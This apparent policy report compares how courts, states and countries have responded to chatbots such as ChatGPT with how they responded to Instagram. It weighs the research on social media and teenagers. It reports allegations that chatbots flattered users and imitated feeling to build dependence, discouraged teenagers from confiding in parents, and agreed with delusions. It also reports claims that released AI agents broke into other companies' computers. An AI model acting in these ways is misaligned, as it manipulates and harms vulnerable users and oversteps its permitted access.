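Florida asks the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from processing minors' data without notice and parental consent, according to EPIC. It also wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. At that maximum, the 75,000 violations a New Mexico jury found against Meta would have cost $750 million, twice the actual penalty.

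Florida prosecutors are also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI. They opened it after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026)).

Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed in their own courts but share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits have long passages in common. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents the same things.

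Bernard and Hendrix single out two claims that resemble those in the case against Meta. The states argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human feeling to increase engagement and make users dependent. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. Other allegations have no parallel in the Meta case. The states accuse OpenAI of releasing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that broke into other companies' computers, and Iowa has a separate count about how the company tested the agents.

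Texas sued on 23 October, and much of its petition follows Florida's. *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that both states attribute OpenAI's growth to a "web of deceit", though Florida valued the company at over $850 billion in June and Texas at over $1.4 trillion in October. Texas wants much more than Meta conceded. It asks the court to make OpenAI block minors from ChatGPT altogether and get an outside evaluator's approval for every new model (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026).

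Texas also relies on a law written for social media, the SCOPE Act of 2023. Courts have blocked parts of it as too vague, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and the state has used the rest against several platforms. The act covers services where users interact with one another and post things for others to see. That description doesn't fit ChatGPT well, so OpenAI may be able to argue that the act doesn't apply.

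Politics may have influenced who sued, and when. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with heavy backing from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Klibanoff notes that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok's sexualised images. Of the eight states that sued on 14 October, only Arizona has a Democratic attorney general, whereas 42 attorneys general from both parties sued Meta in 2023. This makes it less likely that the states sued only out of concern for children, though it does not make the allegations false.

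OpenAI responded to the eight states by citing its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, which it called "industry-leading", but conceded that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Meta likewise urged its competitors to match its settlement (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI also has an argument about timing, since many of the alleged incidents may predate ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that the newer version may be no safer, and the test results so far partly support each side.

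The states sued OpenAI with less evidence than they had against Meta. They had spent about two years investigating Meta and had Frances Haugen's documents to start from. Florida's case against OpenAI relies heavily on news articles, academic studies and OpenAI's own publications. If the cases survive the first motions to dismiss, the states can demand internal files, which might show what OpenAI's staff knew about social media and whether that knowledge influenced them.

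### Warnings and laws

On 25 August 2025, eleven days after Reuters published Meta's chatbot guidelines, 44 attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies. They said that social media had harmed children partly because government watchdogs had acted too slowly, and added, "Lesson learned." Few documents in this history draw a lesson from social media so explicitly. In September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the deaths of users. They had unusual power over the company because it needed them to accept its restructuring plan, which they did in October after it made safety commitments. In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to the industry again, this time about flattering and delusional replies, and asked for outside audits.

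The Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested the chatbots, limited children's use and warned parents. Companies must answer such orders, but receiving one doesn't mean they are accused of breaking the law. Results can take years, as they did when the commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and reported in September 2024. When Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science reviewed the chatbot inquiry in August 2026, it listed the orders but no findings.

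New York passed the first American law on companion chatbots in May 2025, as part of its budget. The law requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and to remind users that they are not talking to a person.

California's SB 243 followed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing material about suicide or self-harm. Companies must also keep sexually explicit material from users they know are minors and regularly remind those users to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots unless companies could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms.

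The industry had already softened SB 243, for example by winning exemptions for smart speakers and video games, and many advocacy groups withdrew their support. The bill's protections for minors share COPPA's weakness, since they apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor. Meta's settlement, by contrast, requires the company to find out whether its users are minors.

In 2026 legislators in 34 states introduced about 100 chatbot bills, and by the end of July governors had signed 16 into law. California and New York enacted more in October. Several states copied SB 243, and ten of the 16 laws have special rules for minors. That focus may be partly due to President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which discouraged states from regulating AI heavily but made an exception for child safety.

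Virginia's legislature consciously tried to learn from social media when it studied chatbots. Its Joint Commission on Technology and Science concluded that social media companies' voluntary promises had mostly failed, that waiting for scientific certainty had left people unprotected, and that secrecy had delayed action. The commission therefore recommended laws that both prevent harm and make companies disclose more. Virginia had not yet passed either of the two chatbot bills that prompted the study.

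Congress has done little more about chatbots than it did about social media. In 2024 the Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it. One bill on chatbots would ban minors from AI companions and require age verification. Another would require break reminders for minors but prevent states from passing their own laws on the same subjects. The House has passed a broader bill, the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to tell users they are not human and to give minors crisis resources and break reminders.

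### Other countries, and the schools

The European Union proposed rules for AI before chatbots were widely used. Its first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, would have required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and banned some systems that exploit children's vulnerability. The ban took effect in February 2025. The EU adopted its equivalent law for social media in 2022, eighteen years after Facebook opened.

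Britain passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, but had designed it for services where users see one another's posts. The regulator, Ofcom, said in 2024 that the act covered chatbots that users make and share, and those that search the web. A chatbot that only talks privately to one person could fall outside it, because Britain had applied the lessons of social media too literally. In February 2026 the government promised to close that gap.

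Since December 2025, Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms, but not from using chatbots. Since March 2026, industry codes have required companion chatbots to keep sexual material and content encouraging self-harm away from children, with fines of up to A$49.5 million.

Schools have moved faster still. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. Both districts had also blocked ChatGPT within about five weeks of its release, largely over cheating, though New York had reversed its decision by May 2023. The districts took far longer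 to restrict phones, and Los Angeles did not vote for a ban until 2024. However, schools can control what happens in class, and many of the chatbot conversations that worry parents take place at home at night.

### How much sooner?

The table counts from the month each product reached 100 million users, which was February 2013 for Instagram and January 2023 for ChatGPT.

| Event | Instagram | ChatGPT |
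|---|---|---|
| First prominent suit blaming its design for a child's death | January 2022: 107 months | August 2025: 31 months |
| First suit by a state over harm to minors | March 2023, Arkansas: 121 months | June 2026, Florida: 41 months |
| First state law on the design of such products | September 2022, California: 115 months, later blocked | May 2025, New York: 28 months |
| First large fine partly over children's data | September 2022, Ireland, €405 million: 115 months | December 2024, Italy, €15 million: 23 months, later annulled |
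| First American penalty over harm to minors | March 2026, New Mexico, $375 million: 157 months | None by December 2026, after 47 months |

OpenAI faced each of the first four events about three to five times sooner than social media companies did. But courts and legislatures deserve less credit than these figures suggest, just as OpenAI deserved less credit for parental controls than counting from launch suggested. By 2023 lawyers already had the design-defect claim and legislators had draft laws to adapt, which others had spent a decade developing.

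Once a scandal broke, however, legislatures acted only slightly faster on chatbots than on social media, if at all. California passed its children's design code twelve months after the first Facebook disclosures of September 2021. New York passed its chatbot law seven months after Garcia sued, and California passed its own twelve months after the suit. Chatbot laws came sooner mostly because the scandal did. The scandal may have come sooner because a chatbot leaves a transcript. The Raines could read their son's conversations, whereas Molly Russell's family had to work out what thousands of separate posts had done to her.

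The clearest evidence that lessons from social media carried over to chatbots comes from the lawyers, and it is better than anything most chatbot makers have published. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which Matthew Bergman founded in 2021 to sue platforms, brought the January 2022 suit against Instagram's owner and later represented Garcia. Its lawyers didn't need to guess which arguments would survive Section 230, because they had already tried them.

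### What did the companies change as a result?

Courts and regulators have directly forced only a few changes. OpenAI added an age question in Italy because the Garante made it a condition of ChatGPT's return. The New Mexico judgment bars Meta's chatbots from romantic and sexual conversations with minors in that state. Character.AI first offered minors' accounts to buyers in its bankruptcy sale, then excluded them after 42 attorneys general objected. In each case, the authorities demanded a specific change that the company had not already made.

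Lawsuits probably led Character.AI to add new protections in October 2024 and determined the timing of OpenAI's parental controls. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, it named questions from regulators as one reason. It didn't say which regulators, and it was also facing lawsuits from families at the time.

The effect of the federal inquiry is harder to isolate. OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction five days after the commission's orders, but also three weeks after the Raines sued and on the day Adam's father testified to the Senate. The effect of SB 243 is also hard to isolate, because ChatGPT was already suggesting breaks when the law passed. A reminder that appeared only for Californians, or only from January 2026, would be much better evidence that the law changed the product.

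Outsiders cannot yet trace any change to the state suits against OpenAI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens eleven weeks after Florida sued. The suit may have affected the launch date, but it came too late to explain the project itself, which built on measures from the previous year. The other nine states sued after the launch. If the suits do have an influence, it will probably show in a settlement or a court order, as it did with Meta.

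## Is social media the right comparison?

If chatbots and social media harm people in different ways, a chatbot maker could have ignored Instagram's history without missing much that mattered. Following that history closely might even have made chatbots worse, because researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, and some of the usual remedies have serious drawbacks.

### A conversation without an audience

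Much of the harm on Instagram involves other people. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) reports that when Arturo Béjar surveyed Instagram users for Meta, 13 percent of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and 28 percent said they had witnessed bullying. A private conversation with ChatGPT has no strangers, classmates or like counts, and nothing in it can spread unless somebody copies it elsewhere. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) highlights two changes Meta made to reduce harmful comparison between teenagers, but neither hiding like counts nor blocking filters that imitate cosmetic surgery offered a lesson for chatbot makers.

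Many people also seem to stay on social media because their friends do, a reason that hardly applies to chatbots. Haidt and Rausch describe a 2023 study, led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, that asked American college students how much money they would need to give up an app for a month. On average, they wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But if most other students on their campus gave it up too, they would on average pay to be rid of it. This is a good argument for an age limit that applies to everyone at once. A teenager who gives up ChatGPT doesn't lose touch with anybody, although one whose classmates all use it for homework may feel at a disadvantage.

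Chatbots can also do harm that a feed can't. Instagram showed Molly Russell many posts about self-harm, but it could not answer her questions, agree with her or remember what she had said the night before. Carozza and Nossel observe that social media moderators deal mainly with what users post, while disputes over chatbots concern what the company's product tells its users. Copying all of Instagram's safeguards would not have protected chatbot users against sycophancy.

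Other lessons concern children and companies, so they apply to both products. A 13-year-old is no better at judging a chatbot's advice than a stranger's post, and a company can't allow for that unless it knows which users are 13. Choosing designs by how often users return is, if anything, riskier with a chatbot, because the company is adjusting the words that a lonely person reads. Both kinds of company also need to measure harm among their users, because they are unlikely to find it if they never look. The lessons about audiences also apply once a chatbot maker adds a feed, as Character.AI and OpenAI did in 2025.

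### Does social media harm teenagers?

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, is the best-known advocate of the view that it does. He and his colleague Zachary Rausch argue separately that social media is not reasonably safe for a teenager who uses it in the ordinary way, and that its spread in the early 2010s caused much of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety that many Western countries then recorded. They ask readers to apply the standard of a civil court, where a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not.

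Some of Haidt and Rausch's evidence is correlational. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Depressed teenagers may just use social media more, so Haidt and Rausch also rely on experiments. An analysis of 32 randomised trials found that people who cut down on social media improved by 0.19 standard deviations on depression and 0.28 on anxiety. An improvement of 0.19 would move someone from the middle of the group to doing better than about 58 percent of it.

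In 2020, Meta ran a trial called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta dismissed the results as tainted by bad publicity and called off further work. The public learned of the trial only in November 2025, through a lawsuit.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is among Haidt's most prominent critics. In *The great rewiring*, a review of his book *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature*, Odgers (2024) wrote that science did not support the book's suggestion that technology was rewiring children's brains and causing an epidemic of mental illness. She feared that blaming social media would distract people from the real causes. She also argued that when studies find a link over time, it suggests that young people who are already troubled use social media more, or differently. Haidt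 and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited don't show this, though they accept that some research finds effects in both directions.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the research in December 2023. They found potential harms and benefits, but concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level. Mark Zuckerberg cited the review to the Senate in Meta's defence. Haidt and Rausch object that the review gave prominence to an analysis of 226 studies that had combined depression and anxiety with much broader measures of wellbeing. In that analysis, social media use had a correlation of only 0.01 with the combined measure, but 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two things have in common, which is about 2 percent for depression and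 3 percent for anxiety. One side considers that too little to justify new policy, while the other compares it with risks that governments already act on.

The two sides also read the experiments differently. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 of them and found an average improvement of 0.088 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Other researchers divided the same trials by length and found that breaks of under a week made people feel worse, by 0.175 standard deviations, while longer breaks made them feel better, by 0.156. People may miss an app for the first few days, which would explain the difference. But dividing data after seeing the overall result can produce patterns by chance, and participants in these trials know they have given something up, which may affect their answers.

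Both sides could be partly right, because an average can hide a great deal of harm. Suppose social media raises depression by a full standard deviation in 5 percent of teenagers and has no effect on the rest. The average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, which many surveys would miss, yet about a million teenagers in the United States alone would be much worse off. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* makes a similar distinction about a 2026 study from Manchester that detected no effect. It also cites a 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents in which digital technology explained 0.4 percent of the variation in wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes.

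Experts can also disagree because they read different research. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescents. The reports drew on similar types of study but shared less than 1 percent of their sources. The World Happiness Report (2026) published both this comparison and Haidt and Rausch's chapter. Its editors took a middle position, concluding that heavy users are at risk, especially in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but that the decline in young people's wellbeing has many causes.

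That seems about right, and it is enough for the comparison with chatbots. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents encounter direct harms such as bullying and sexual predators on these platforms every year. A company doesn't need to know what caused a national trend in depression to protect children it can see being harmed.

### Australia's first results

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which began on 10 December 2025, has so far mostly tested whether platforms enforce an age limit, so it is not yet a good test of who is right.

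The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and again three months later. *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. The share using at least one of these platforms fell less, from almost 86 percent to just over 81, because many children carried on without an account of their own. Wellbeing barely changed, which is unsurprising when so few children had stopped using the platforms.

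Children didn't need tricks to keep their accounts, because the platforms had done so little to check their ages. Half of those who still had accounts said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Only 7 percent had used a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over. If the law had worked, daily use should have been noticeably lower just below the threshold. They found no clear difference, but they had chosen a sample size to detect a gap of 45 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. A second round of the survey is due in December 2026.

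These results support the lesson that companies need to find out which users are children, though they can't settle the argument between Haidt and Odgers. A minimum age achieves little if the company takes users' word for how old they are, and most chatbots launched that way. The Australian survey also found that, among children who had used social media in the previous month, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23 to 33 percent. Some parents may have assumed that the law had dealt with the problem.

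How often children used chatbots did not change significantly. This is some evidence against the worry that teenagers who lose Instagram will turn to ChatGPT instead, but it is limited because most of the children hadn't lost Instagram.

### What Meta's settlement doesn't prove

Meta's agreement in August 2026 to pay the states up to about $17 billion does not prove that Instagram harms children, because companies also settle to avoid the risk of a trial. Calvert notes that the four states whose claims had reached trial were seeking roughly $200 billion. Even if Meta had been 90 percent sure of winning, a 10 percent chance of losing that much would have given it an expected loss of $20 billion, more than it agreed to pay.

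The states also alleged that Meta had deceived the public about risks and had collected data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. A court could have found against Meta on both claims without resolving the scientific dispute over whether Instagram makes teenagers depressed. A verdict for one injured person also doesn't establish what a product does to teenagers on average, and Character.AI's settlements with families are no better as evidence of causation.

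### Copying the wrong remedies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund, argued in August 2026 that legislators were recycling bad social media policies. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) opposes mandatory age checks and time limits, bans for minors, and laws against sycophancy. It objects that age checks require adults to give up privacy, and that children can get around a time limit by opening a second account. Rules that restrict "sexual" or "violent" conversations also force companies to decide whether a question about sexual orientation or a historical massacre counts.

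ITIF particularly objects to comparisons with tobacco. It argues that all cigarettes contain the same dangerous compounds, whereas chatbots differ from one another, and that "addiction" is not a medically accurate term for using them. It may be right about the term, but a design can be objectionable whether or not users meet a clinical definition of addiction. One example is a companion app that tells a user who is trying to leave that it exists solely for them.

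ITIF's defence of flattery is weaker. It cites research showing that people prefer sycophantic chatbots even when the advice is bad, and concludes that removing the flattery would remove the reason many people use them. But Cheng and colleagues found that the flattery people liked also made them less willing to repair a quarrel. Users' preferences can't show that a feature is good for them when the feature affects their judgement. ITIF does have a point about drafting. One Californian bill uses the phrase "excessively sycophantic", and a court would struggle to separate that from politeness. That is a reason to be careful with legislation, but it doesn't excuse a company from running its own tests.

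ITIF proposes a "child flag" instead of age checks for all users. A parent would set it once on a child's device, and apps with age-restricted material would have to check for it. ITIF also supports procedures for suicidal users, labels on paid content and parental controls over chatbots that reward daily visits. So it accepts some lessons from social media, mainly those that give parents control without placing requirements on adult users.

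The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued against age checks in its criticism of Meta's settlement. EFF points out that the deal limits how many teenagers Meta may mistake for adults, but not how many adults it may mistake for teenagers. Those adults get only a right to appeal. A parent who supervises a teenager's account can see the username of everyone who messages the teenager. EFF also fears that states will press Meta to hide useful information, because Meta has already applied its rules on sexual material and restricted goods to posts about breast self-examination and abortion pills.

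These objections are stronger for chatbots. People tell chatbots about illnesses and family secrets that they would never post, so linking an identity document to an account could expose far more. However, the privacy argument applies mainly to collecting documents and face scans. A company can avoid collecting new data by giving its cautious version to everyone whose age it doesn't know, though adults then lose access to some material unless they agree to an age check.

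Child safety groups answer that voluntary tools miss many of the children who most need them. Common Sense Media complains that parental controls rely too much on parents, and the same complaint applies to a child flag. The group has also advised that nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots, which a company can't enforce without some way of telling who is under 18. Its chief executive, James Steyer, said the message of Meta's settlement was "build child safety in, or courts and legislatures will make you" (quoted by Tech Policy Press).

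Haidt and Rausch offer a more general answer, based on the consequences of being wrong. If social media is safe, an age limit only makes children wait a few years for an account, and they have other ways to reach their friends. If it is dangerous, doing nothing harms millions. This argument is persuasive for Instagram but less so for chatbots, because some teenagers may have nobody else to ask for help.

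### Who might lose from caution

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed as treatment. In 2017 Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile published a trial with 70 people aged 18 to 28. Half used Woebot, a chatbot that led them through scripted exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, and the others received an e-book about depression. After two weeks the Woebot group had fewer symptoms of depression than the e-book group.

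In March 2025, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a larger trial, which tested Therabot, a chatbot that writes its own replies. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Therabot users improved considerably more. But experts had written the conversations that Therabot learned from, and staff monitored its use for safety, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT. Using a waiting list as the comparison also makes it easier to find a benefit, because people often feel better when anyone offers them help.

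Companion chatbots may help with loneliness, at least briefly. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2024 that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Zhao and colleagues later found that people became less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks. These findings are compatible, because a chat can make someone feel better that evening and still replace a call to a friend.

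None of these trials enrolled anyone under 18, so the case that chatbots help teenagers rests mostly on argument. ITIF notes that a shortage of mental health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans, that treatment is expensive, and that a chatbot is available at any hour. A teenager whose parents are the problem may be safer talking to a chatbot than to them. A company that shuts such a teenager out, or answers every mention of sadness with only a phone number, may leave them with no help. The danger Jodi Halpern saw in Character.AI's ban is greatest for children who are already attached to a character.

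Most of the benefit, however, doesn't seem to depend on the features critics want to remove. Woebot helped people with exercises, without romance or flattery. A chatbot can refuse to describe a method of suicide and still keep talking, ask who else is at home and help a frightened teenager work out what to say to them. Companionship is the hard case, because the attachment that comforts a lonely user also makes the chatbot difficult to leave. A company that restricts companionship could learn more about what users lose by restricting it for one group before another and comparing how the two groups fare.

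### What a company could have known in late 2022

The evidence on social media harms was mixed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it would be unreasonable to expect the company to have settled the science first. The Facebook disclosures and the coroner's letter about Molly Russell were public, but large studies had found tiny average effects, and the National Academies' review was still a year away. Nobody has yet shown that hiding like counts or limiting hours makes teenagers healthier, so OpenAI couldn't have known it then.

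A chatbot company could still have learned from the uncertainty about social media's harms. Facebook and Instagram had reached hundreds of millions of people before anyone had good evidence of how they affected 14-year-olds, and by then the companies held most of the data. A new company could have avoided this by measuring its product's effects from the first day. It could have asked users their age, given the most cautious version to those who were young or wouldn't say, and checked a sample of conversations for distress, with privacy protections. It could also have avoided treating return visits as proof that people were better off. These steps cost little compared with training a model, and they make sense whether Haidt or Odgers is right.

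No one could have learned from social media's history that a chatbot might agree with a user's delusions, or that its safeguards might weaken over hundreds of messages. Companies had to learn this from chatbots themselves, though OpenAI already had the example of Replika to learn from.

Meta could be held to a higher standard than any newcomer because it also had the results of Project Mercury, which outsiders did not see until 2025.
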